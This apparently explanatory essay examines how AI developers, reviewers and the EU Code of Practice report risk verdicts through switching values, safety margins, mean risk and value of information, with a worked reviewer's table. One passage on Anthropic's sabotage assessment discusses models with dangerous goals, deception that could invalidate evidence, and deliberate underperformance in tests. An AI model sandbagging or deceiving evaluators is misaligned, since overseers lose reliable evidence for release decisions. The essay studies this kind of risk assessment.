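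Righetti's estimate of 0.03 attempts per million lies between two rough comparisons. The lower one is based on about two comparable cases in 30 years, which he converts to about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. The higher one is the rate of known attempts to assassinate US presidents, about 0.1 per million people a year. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate to within a factor of several, as with the two foiled bombings in the body scanner dispute. Righetti calls this input one of the weakest in the model and suggests that government agencies with secret information might be able to improve it. A better estimate of the attempt rate would help more than a more precise value of a life, which could also reverse the published verdict but has no bearing on how likely an attack is.

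## What developers, outside reviewers and the EU Code of Practice now report

Righetti published a value and a range for every input, so an outsider can work out how far each one would have to move to change the verdict. But his estimate does not determine whether a company releases a model. AI companies have begun to publish some of the reasons for their release decisions, and those that follow a voluntary European code also have to justify these decisions to a regulator. Companies usually express their verdicts in words or as capability levels, which makes the distance to a tolerance line hard to calculate.

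### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also comply in other ways, and from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information or recall models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

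The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the EU Code of Practice in full. For each major risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company chooses the tiers itself and must explain how they keep the risk acceptable. It may not go ahead with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable.

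When a company compares a model with its risk tiers, it has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must allow for the model improving after the assessment, testers missing some of what it can do, and safeguards failing. The company also has to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, much as HM Treasury asks planners to consider past cost overruns.

The Code does not specify how wide the margin must be. For a model that resembles one already assessed, it calls for a "sufficiently wide" margin, which also leaves the width to the company. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, publishes a template that companies can adapt (METR, 2025). It draws mainly on the Code and likewise calls for "appropriate" margins.

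The developer's four-step chain from the first section shows why the width matters. The developer's estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year and its tolerance line is 10 in 10,000. Suppose improvements after the assessment double the attackers' chance of producing a weapon, the tests had understated that chance by half, and attackers get past the safeguards three times as often as expected.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Estimate with this error alone |
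|---|---|---|
| The model improves after the assessment | 2 times higher | 2 in 10,000 |
| The tests understated what it can do | 2 times higher | 2 in 10,000 |
| The safeguards work less well than expected | 3 times higher | 3 in 10,000 |
| All of these | 12 times higher | 12 in 10,000 |

A company that checked these errors separately would conclude that its estimate was safely below the line, but together they put it over. The Code requires the margin to account for all of them but doesn't explain how to combine them. It also requires a company that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator to allow for the extra uncertainty, but it gives no figure for that either.

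### Conditions and dates

The Code's reporting rules come closer to switching values. A company must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that gives details of the safety margins and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. The AI Office may let a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must include the margins and the conditions.

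A condition of this kind is a switching value, although the company may state it in words. A figure would be easier to check, but switching values calculated by moving one input at a time would make poor conditions. For the safeguards in the chain, that value is 1, so a company that used it would promise to reassess the risk only if the safeguards failed every time. In the table, the estimate crosses the line when the safeguards fail 30% of the time and production has reached 0.2. Neither input has reached its own switching value at that point, so separate conditions would not prompt an update. The company would need a lower figure for each input or a condition on the whole estimate.

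The Code also requires a company to estimate how far off it is from having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the full report at least every six months, so a margin that allows for improvement should last at least that long. In the chain, production could grow by 47% a month for six months before the estimate reached the line, if nothing else changed. If the other three steps were each already 1.5 times worse than the developer thought, the limit would be 20% a month.

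Outsiders may not see any of this. The AI Office receives the full report, but the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but companies may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office is therefore best placed to judge whether a margin is wide enough. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that it needed many more skilled staff.

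The Code also states that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Like the NRC's lighter reviews, this approach works only if low risk estimates are trustworthy.

### Capability levels in place of risk levels

Companies' tolerance lines are usually capability thresholds, levels of performance at which a company must add protections or stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises using these thresholds in place of risk levels, because they often leave out outside factors such as the number of attackers. It also finds that companies often omit the safety margins that rules like the Code require. The Code partly allows the substitution, since its tiers must include capabilities but need not include risk estimates. It separately requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do this in words such as "moderate".

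A practical reason to use capability thresholds is that a developer can test its model before release but can't observe how many people would attempt an attack. However, anyone who derives such a threshold from a tolerance for harm has to assume values for the inputs that the test doesn't measure.

In the four-step chain, the capability threshold might be a 0.5 chance that an assisted group produces a weapon, which is that input's switching value. If twice as many groups attempt attacks as the developer assumed, the threshold should be 0.25, although the model has not changed. If the developer wants a margin that covers all three other inputs being too low by a factor of two, then

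threshold = 0.001 ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.0625,

which is an eighth of the original threshold and only just above the central estimate of 0.05. A model that was comfortably below the threshold without a margin would now be within 25% of it. A real threshold would also be a test score, so the developer would have to know how the scores relate to attackers' chances, which was one of Anthropic's difficulties with its 2025 limits on uplift.

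According to *Open Problems*, Meta uses thresholds to trigger decisions such as not releasing a model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have used them to trigger particular protections. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how far an input is from its switching value and what the company would do if the input reached it.

Many companies also report marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline may be the company's previous model or a competitor's, and it can change. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds no more than 20% to its predecessor's risk, and the first model's estimated risk is a tenth of the tolerance line. If each new model adds the full 20%, every model passes this test, but the thirteenth after the first is over the tolerance line because 1.2¹³ is about 10.7. *Open Problems* compares this to boiling a frog slowly.

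The Code limits this drift. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one and skip some duties only if the older model passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. A new model with small gains in capability still counts as similar if those gains don't materially increase the risk. A company could therefore use a 20% increase each time only if it could show that 20% was immaterial, and the Code doesn't set a figure for that either.

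### What twelve companies commit to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it relied on terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

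A reader cannot calculate a switching value for a line like that. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Stating the tolerance would let outsiders see when the company relaxes it. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, so the limits of what is currently possible do not fully explain low scores. Companies have the least room to improve this way in analysing and evaluating risk, where the combined best practice scores only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods there may still be under development, whereas companies can copy good governance from other industries.

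The scores describe what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice. Some are also out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August.

### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, covers all of the company's models and sorts catastrophic risks into four categories. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

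| Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups get known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups create new chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The last verdict gives a level of risk and describes in words how wide the range is. That description doesn't show whether the range crosses a tolerance line, since "low, but with substantial uncertainty" could describe a claim that would hold under any credible error or one that a small error would overturn.

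Anthropic also describes some distances in words. It considered Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, "far from" being able to fully automate the research in question, and judged that the model was "not yet" able to help well-resourced groups with new weapons. "Far from" suggests more room than "not yet", but neither phrase indicates how much a test result would have to change to alter the finding.

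Anthropic is more specific about the assumptions behind its verdict that the risk of sabotage is "very low". It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would consider such harm highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The chance of sabotage would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. These cases show which inputs could change the verdict and in which direction each would have to move. Opus 4.6 is somewhere between them, since Anthropic describes it as highly capable but not fully reliable on many tasks that would take a specialist hours. To find a switching value, a reader would need to know how much more reliable the model could become, or how much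 less review it could get, before the risk was no longer "very low".

The assumptions can also fail together. Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 has no consistent dangerous goals and that it is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If the second belief were wrong, both the evidence for the first and the results of capability tests would be weaker. Anthropic discusses whether the model could have distorted its assessment by deliberately underperforming in tests. A table that changed one assumption at a time would not show this dependence, just as it did not show the dependence between reactor batteries and the operators who rely on them.

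The report includes a figure for the size of the harm. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by half or more. An increase of half would add 0.5 in 1,000 to a baseline probability of 1 in 1,000, but 50 in 1,000 to a baseline of 1 in 10. An outsider therefore needs the baseline, or at least a range for it, to compare the added risk with an absolute line.

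Anthropic reports on marginal risk, but it also considers what the risk would be if every AI developer had models and practices like its own. That helps with the moving-baseline problem, because a comparison with competitors alone would not show a rise in risk across the whole industry. The company judges that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because being in the industry lets it do things that may benefit society. Under that test, smaller benefits than expected could change the decision even if the risk estimate was right. The Green Book asks departments with benefits they cannot price to work out how large those benefits would have to be, and the same question would suit Anthropic's test.

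### Verdicts that depend on a few experts

Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a new chemical or biological weapon. Most of the evidence came from sessions in which people with and without expertise questioned the model. They found that it lacked good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and that its technical advice was not well calibrated. Outside reviewers who read the published evidence in September 2026 agreed that the model probably did not cross this threshold, but they were concerned that the conclusion depended on so few people, possibly fewer than ten experts, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

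Suppose one qualified expert in five would have judged the model good enough. A panel of three would contain no such expert 51% of the time, and a panel of ten would contain none 11% of the time. Unanimous doubt from three people is therefore weak evidence that few experts would judge the model good enough. Anthropic could show how far its verdict is from changing by publishing each expert's rating and the rating at which the verdict would change.

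The reviewers also questioned an automated biology test that compared the model with human participants. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the model's computing budget grows. Outsiders could then estimate a switching value, the budget at which the model reaches a score that matters. A real attacker might have a much larger budget than the test allowed.

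Outside review may not solve these problems. *Open Problems* cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. It also reports that tests in which assessors see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Both problems would usually make the risk estimate too low, so favourable verdicts from a developer and an assessor with limited access may share the same error. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its unpublished evidence on chemical and biological risks, although it let outside groups test an earlier version of the model for some other dangers. The reviewers therefore could not examine all the evidence behind the conclusion they found plausible.

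### Quantitative risk models

The research organisation SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, has also developed a method that produces numerical risk estimates. The chain of attempts, successful attack steps and damage described in the first section comes from its 2025 methodology. As *Open Problems* summarises it, analysts choose representative attacks and break each into a sequence of events. They estimate the risk without AI, then use test scores and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step. Statistical software combines the steps into an overall estimate.

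SaferAI's researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems* describes a simplified example in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to small businesses. The AI increases both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. If each rises by 50%, losses rise by 125%, since 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. Readers can test such combinations against any tolerance line if the published model includes the inputs and their ranges as well as the total.

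*Open Problems* warns that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision. It finds no clear guidance on how to report estimates that people can use but that still show the uncertainty and the different ways harm could happen. This gets harder with more attack models, because a company then has to add up the risks or judge each one separately. *Open Problems* also finds that companies' safety policies often don't specify how to decide whether the combined risk is acceptable.

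Test scores are also a weak point, because one undetected capability can make several inputs wrong. In the four-step chain, suppose the tests missed a capability that doubles the chance of an attempt to 0.4, raises the chance of production to 0.6, and triples the chance of large-scale harm to 0.3. The risk would be

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 72 in 10,000,

seven times the tolerance line. Let q be the probability that the tests missed such a capability. The mean risk in units of 1 in 10,000 is then (1 − q) + 72q, which reaches the line of 10 when q is 12.7%.

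The missed capability could dominate the estimate long before that, accounting for more than half of the mean risk once q exceeds 1.4% and 79% of it when q is 5%. At that point, better data on the other inputs would do little to improve the estimate. A reviewer should therefore ask for q, or at least for evidence about how often similar tests have missed something. The Code requires companies to consider the accuracy of past assessments, which would provide that evidence if they reported it.

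### A score of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.25

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The first section's example, in which an organisation accepts a risk score of 0.18 because its threshold is 0.25, comes from a 2026 paper on how to write one. The example is only an illustration, but many real verdicts have the same form, and applying the Code's questions shows what is missing.

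The example doesn't break the score down, so it could be the average of 0.17 from testing and 0.19 from field data, or of 0.06 from testing and 0.30 from field data. In the second case, the field data alone would put the system over the threshold. The weight given to the field data would then have a switching value of 79%, because 0.06 × 0.21 + 0.30 × 0.79 is about 0.25. Someone who thought laboratory tests were almost no guide to real use would reject the system without disputing either measurement.

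The example also doesn't show how the 39% margin is divided among the kinds of error the Code lists. If later improvements, weak testing and failing safeguards each raise the score by 12%, it reaches 0.253 and the system should not have been accepted. Even if the score is right on the day of the decision, it must grow by less than 5.6% a month to stay below the threshold for six months. The organisation could have reported that figure in one line, along with the growth in earlier versions.

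## Central estimate, distance or chance of crossing: what a reviewer should report

An organisation with a risk score of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.25 could publish the score, the 39% rise that would take it to the threshold, or the probability that the true risk is above the threshold. Someone who distrusts the model behind the score would publish none of these. There is a serious argument for each choice, and health economists have debated the first for more than 25 years.

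### The case for the mean

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argues that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest mean net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Claxton considers such significance rules arbitrary and says that following them loses money or health.

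He reasons that patients need some treatment today, so keeping the old one because the evidence for the new one is weak is also a choice, and may be wrong. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post about his paper, adds that the loss from a wrong choice is the same in either direction, so it makes no difference which treatment is current practice. The best policy on average is to choose the treatment with the higher mean.

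Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* reanalyses a Scottish trial of treatments for unexplained infertility. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than waiting did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Each extra birth cost £5,604, and the lowest value that people put on one in surveys was £10,000. Under Claxton's rule, the health service would pay for insemination. A service that required significance would save money but, on the best available estimate, have six fewer live births for every 100 women.

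In this view, uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to collect more evidence. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on judging medical prediction models, illustrates this with a statistician choosing between two buses. The statistician should take the one that looks better on the data so far, and might then record more journey times for the next trip. Requiring statistical significance before using a prediction model could take samples in the millions.

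A reviewer who followed Claxton would compare the mean risk with the tolerance line, as the NRC does for reactors. If the plausible ranges from the first section are treated as lognormal 90% ranges, the developer's four-step chain has a mean risk of 4.3 in 10,000 a year. The claim passes because this is below the line of 10 in 10,000.

The mean has to reflect everything the analyst knows, not just the latest measurement. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, notes that a Bayesian decision depends on the measured effect alone only if the analyst starts with no idea of how large the effect might be. Suppose a study measures a benefit of 10 with a standard error of 10, and the benefits of similar innovations are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate is then 5, so an innovation that costs 7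 is not worth buying. Similarly, the uplift of 2.53 that Anthropic measured in a small trial can't yet serve as the mean in Claxton's rule. Anthropic would first have to combine it with earlier trials and whatever else it knows about how much such tools help.

Claxton's own colleagues later limited the rule. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* explains that an agency may be right to withhold a treatment with the higher mean if approving it would prevent useful research or commit money the agency could not recover. Dakin and Wordsworth's other trial is an example. Nasal steroids for children with glue ear cost £347 per extra child cured, well below a limit of £1,000. But the chance that steroids improve the cure rate at all was at most 65%, and by another measure of health the children given them did slightly worse. Dakin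 and Wordsworth thought it might be better to use the drug only in research for now.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo harm already done. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A mean slightly below the line is therefore a better reason to release a model on the developer's servers than to release it for download. Comparing the mean with the line also assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who regards a 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives as equivalent to losing 100 for certain. Governments that set tolerance lines for catastrophes may not regard the two as equivalent.

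### The case for distances

A reviewer who reports switching values only has to judge whether an input could be wrong by a given amount, which is often much easier than defending a value for every input, as reporting the mean requires. Suppose two reviewers of the chain disagree about how often groups attempt attacks, one putting the chance at 0.05 a year and the other at 0.5. With the other inputs at their central estimates, the risk is 0.25 in 10,000 on the first figure and 2.5 in 10,000 on the second. Both are below the tolerance line, so the reviewers can leave that disagreement unsettled and focus on production, where their disagreement could change the answer.

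A reviewer outside the company seldom has the data to build a rival model, and a developer can easily dismiss a rival number as another guess. It is harder for the developer to dismiss a report that the claim fails if production is above 0.5 and that one of its own five experts said 0.6, because it then has to explain why that expert is wrong. Switching values also require no probability distributions, which for AI risk are mostly invented. If a later test suggests that production is 0.2, anyone with the table can still compare that figure with 0.5.

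These advantages depend on somebody making the comparison, which TSA did not do with its break-even rate for body scanners.

### The chance of crossing and the value of more information

The chance of crossing uses all the ranges at once, so it counts joint errors that a list of single switching values misses. A regulator with a legal limit is also likely to want to know how probable it is that the system breaks that limit. The rule in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the 90th percentile with the line, which amounts to allowing a 10% chance of crossing. The chain with its plausible ranges has an 8.9% chance, so it would pass.

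The chance of crossing the tolerance line gives a small overshoot the same weight as a disaster. The expected value of perfect information corrects for this by measuring how much better a decision-maker would do, on average, if all uncertainty were removed before the decision.

Suppose a developer could completely remove the risk of a large attack with stronger safeguards costing £10 million a year, and that such an attack would do £10 billion of harm. The safeguards then pay for themselves if the yearly risk is above 1 in 1,000, which is the developer's tolerance line. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance it is 40 in 10,000.

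The mean risk is 8.8 in 10,000, so the expected harm without stronger safeguards is £8.8 million a year. That is less than £10 million, and a developer who goes by the mean does without them. If the developer could learn the true risk first, it would keep the existing safeguards in the milder case, with expected harm of £1 million, and pay £10 million for better ones in the other. The average cost would be

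0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = £2.8 million,

and the expected value of perfect information is 8.8 − 2.8, or £6.0 million a year.

Now suppose the risk in the bad case is 12 in 10,000 instead of 40. The chance of crossing is still 20%, but the mean falls to 3.2 in 10,000 and perfect information is worth only £3.2 million − £2.8 million = £0.4 million. The two developers would report the same chance of crossing, but the first could justify spending up to fifteen times as much on information.

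Health economists use the same calculation to decide which research to pay for. In an example from Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, the best of three treatments on current evidence gives an average of 13 units of health. Doctors who knew in advance which treatment would be best would achieve an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, it is worth 943 units after discounting, or $47 million at $50,000 per unit. A study that costs more than this is not worth doing, and a cheaper one may not be either, because no real study removes all the uncertainty. The chosen treatment is the wrong choice in three of the five simulated cases but still has the highest mean, so a high chance of error doesn't by itself make a decision bad.

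The value of information can be close to zero even when the estimate is very uncertain. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, estimated how many strokes a country would avoid each year if it halved air pollution from transport. The 95% range was 118 to 806, almost a sevenfold spread. If the government will act on any figure above 100, there is hardly any reason to study the question further.

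Analysts can also calculate the value of learning one input exactly. The table shows the results for the chain, using the same £10 million and £10 billion figures and the plausible ranges from the first section.

| What the developer learns exactly | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | £0.25 million |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | £0.25 million |
| Chance of producing a weapon | £1.1 million |
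| Chance of large-scale harm | £0.17 million |
| All four | £1.9 million |

The values of learning each input separately do not add up to the value of learning all four. Fenwick and colleagues therefore recommend treating inputs as a group when one study would inform them together. A reviewer can also use the table to set a research budget. Paying £500,000 for a laboratory study of production might be sensible, but paying the same for better intelligence on attempts would not.

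### The case against any single figure

If the model omits a route to disaster or connects the steps wrongly, the mean, the distances and the chance of crossing are all wrong, and nothing in the figures reveals the error. A reviewer who signs off on "8.9%" may also lead readers to trust the model more than they should. On this view, the reviewer should leave out the total and describe the routes to harm, the evidence on each, and the parts that nobody understands.

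The argument is strongest when experts disagree about how an attack would unfold, and weaker when they can describe the rival versions. Fenwick and colleagues call this structural uncertainty, much the same thing as the NRC's model uncertainty, and note that an analyst can often turn a choice between models into an input with its own probability. The two risks in the safeguards example could come from two rival models, one giving 1 in 10,000 and the other 40 in 10,000. With a weight w on the second model, the mean reaches the line when

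(1 − w) + 40w = 10,

so w is 23%. People who can't agree on which model is right may still agree on whether the pessimistic one deserves that much weight.

The figures will always leave out some structural uncertainty, because nobody can assign a weight to a model that no one has thought of. But dropping the figures doesn't remove that uncertainty. A verdict such as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" still depends on someone's assumptions about how an attack would happen, and readers are less likely to find errors in those assumptions if they are unstated.

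### Objections to reporting distances

Developers have reason to make their estimates low, and a distance measured from a biased estimate will be biased too. Of the figures a reviewer could report, the switching value for production is the hardest to distort in this way, because it doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate of production. If the unbiased estimate were 0.1 and the developer claimed 0.05, the switching value would stay at 0.5, but the switching factor would double from 5 to 10, the mean risk would fall from 8.6 to 4.3 in 10,000, and the chance of crossing would fall from 17% to 8.9%.

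Errors in the other inputs can make a switching value wrong. If each of the other three inputs should be 1.5 times as high, the true switching value for production is 0.15 instead of 0.5. A reviewer who suspects a general bias should recalculate every switching value with figures that the developer did not choose.

Another objection is that whoever sets the plausible ranges largely determines the verdicts. If the developer persuaded the reviewer to lower the top of production's range from 0.6 to 0.4, the switching value of 0.5 would fall outside it, and the verdict would change from "could flip the decision" to "could not". The chance of crossing would fall only from 8.9% to 7.8%. The verdict can change abruptly because it depends on whether the switching value is above or below the end of the range, so the table has to show both numbers.

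The reviewer can reduce this problem by fixing the ranges before calculating the switching values and recording their sources. Developers can also make the table look more thorough by splitting steps, but a row for joint switching makes this visible, because the factor by which all the steps must change together to cross the tolerance line gets smaller as the number of steps grows.

A path missing from the model has no switching value, but the reviewer can calculate how much risk the missing paths would together have to add to reach the line. For the chain, that is 9 in 10,000 a year, which would take 18 omissions the size of the model theft in the first section, or one very large one.

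To judge whether missing paths could plausibly add enough risk to cross the tolerance line, a reviewer needs some record of what earlier models left out, and for AI hardly any exists. But including a row for missing paths at least requires the reviewer to give an answer. Fenwick and colleagues warn that leaving out an input for lack of data is the same as assuming that its value is certain. Similarly, a model that leaves out a path assumes that the path's risk is exactly zero.

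Jackson and colleagues point out that holding the other inputs fixed ignores the uncertainty about them, a problem Pieters and colleagues also found in the typhoid models. This makes a large difference in the chain if the developer judges by the mean risk. When the other three steps can vary over their ranges, the mean reaches the tolerance line with production at 0.25, half the usual switching value. The chance of an attempt, which previously had no switching value, now has one of 0.59.

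### What happened to the fragility index

Medical researchers have published a distance of this kind for about a decade, and their experience suggests how readers might misuse the reviewer's table. The fragility index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's significant result to lose significance. According to *Fragility measures for typical cases*, Feinstein proposed an earlier version that measured the change in the estimated effect, and Walsh and colleagues turned it into a count of patients. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, date the present index to 2014.

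Suppose one patient in 100 dies on a new treatment and nine in 100 die on the old one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small trials, gives a p-value of 0.018. One more death on the new treatment would raise it to 0.058, so the index is 1.

Low figures like this sound alarming, and they are common. An abstract in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019) covers 166 trials in anaesthesia and critical care that had significant results, half of which had an index of 3 or less. But extra patients are expensive, so researchers tend to recruit only about as many as they need to reach significance. We would therefore expect sensibly planned trials to pass by only a few patients, even if the treatments work. Oeding and colleagues call for more careful interpretation of the index in their own field.

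The index also depends on choices that the reader may not see. *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R* (Lin and Chu, 2022) lists the group whose outcomes the analyst changes, the statistical test and the significance level. All three matter in the example. The index is 2 if the analyst removes deaths from the old treatment instead of adding them to the new one, or if the analyst uses the chi-squared test, another common choice. At a significance level of 1% instead of 5%, Fisher's test finds no significant result to overturn.

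Heston (2023), in *The Robustness Index*, also criticises such measures for depending on the size of the trial. A larger trial in which 945 of 10,000 patients die on the new treatment and 1,055 of 10,000 on the old has a chi-squared p-value just over 0.009, as the small trial does. The index is 2 for the small trial and 27 for the large one, which makes the large trial look much sturdier. As a share of patients, though, the figures are 1% and 0.14%, so the small trial looks sturdier. A reviewer can cause the same confusion by reporting some margins as ratios and others as differences.

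The more basic problem is that the index measures the distance to a p-value of 0.05, which is of little use to a doctor because nothing that matters to patients changes there. With two deaths in 100 instead of one, the new treatment is no longer statistically significantly better, but two deaths are still far fewer than nine, and Claxton would still choose it. The distance to a tolerance line in an AI risk claim is likewise worth reporting only if someone has a good reason for the line.

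Epidemiologists have a similar figure, the E-value, for studies that observe people without assigning them to groups. Suppose people who take a certain drug have twice the risk of a disease. The drug may be harmless, and the difference may come from something the researchers didn't measure, such as smoking. The E-value is how strongly that hidden factor would have to be linked to both the drug and the disease to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR, it is

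E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

which is 3.41 when the ratio is 2. Smoking could account for the doubled risk if it were at least 3.41 times as common among people who take the drug and also raised the risk of the disease at least 3.41 times.

The E-value is thus a joint switching factor that assumes both errors are the same size. It is not a minimum for each error, though it is easy to misread that way. A factor that is 2.5 times as common among people who take the drug and raises the risk of disease sixfold would also explain the result, even though 2.5 is below the E-value of 3.41.

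The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so two studies that both find a doubled risk get an E-value of 3.41, even if one corrected for smoking, age and income and the other corrected for nothing. It becomes informative when researchers compare it with the strength of known confounders. A switching factor of 10 also needs an outside comparison to be informative when every input in the chain has that same factor.

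### A reviewer's table

A reviewer should report the switching values first, then the mean and the chance of crossing. The mean is the best guide to a decision that the developer can reverse, and the chance of crossing shows how likely the claim is to be wrong, but neither helps a reader judge whether a doubt about one input matters. The table below is an example for the four-step chain. Its ranges and their sources are invented, and the range for production comes from the five imaginary experts in the first section.

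The table has two columns of switching values. In one column, the other inputs stay at their medians. In the second column, they vary over their ranges, and the switching value is the one at which the mean risk reaches the tolerance line.

| Input | Central estimate (median) | Switching value, others at medians | Switching value, others uncertain | Plausible range and its source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
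| A group attempts an attack | 0.2 | None | 0.59 | 0.05 to 0.5, police records | Cannot flip the decision alone |
| It gets past the safeguards | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.3, outside testers | Borderline, at the very top of its range |
| It produces a weapon | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.6, five experts | Could flip the decision alone |
| The harm reaches the line's scale | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.4, past outbreaks | Could flip it, given the doubt about the other steps |
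| Paths left out of the model | 0 | 9 in 10,000 | 5.7 in 10,000 | None available | Unresolved |
| Joint switching, all four steps | As above | 0.29, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.14 | Not applicable | Each value is inside its range | Could flip the decision |

Below the table, the reviewer would write that the median risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the mean is 4.3 in 10,000 and the chance of crossing the line is 8.9%, assuming independent errors and lognormal ranges. The assumptions belong next to the figures, because both the mean and the chance of crossing would be higher if the experts shared a bias.

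The joint-switching entry gives the most likely combination of errors that brings the estimate to the tolerance line, called the design point in the section on joint errors. None of its four values would look strange to the people who supplied the ranges, and a developer who disputes the verdict has to say which of them is impossible.

The two columns give different switching values for the scale of harm. With the other three steps held at their medians, the scale of harm changes the decision only if every attack does full harm. When uncertainty about those steps is included, a value of 0.28 is enough, and past outbreaks are consistent with values up to 0.4. A developer shown only the first column would conclude that better evidence on production is all it needs.

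For this chain, the reviewer could reasonably conclude that the claim holds for the mean estimate but depends mainly on five people's opinions about one step. That might be enough for a service the developer can switch off. Before a release it could not undo, the developer should get better evidence on production, narrow the ranges for the other steps where it can, and have someone outside the company look for missing paths.
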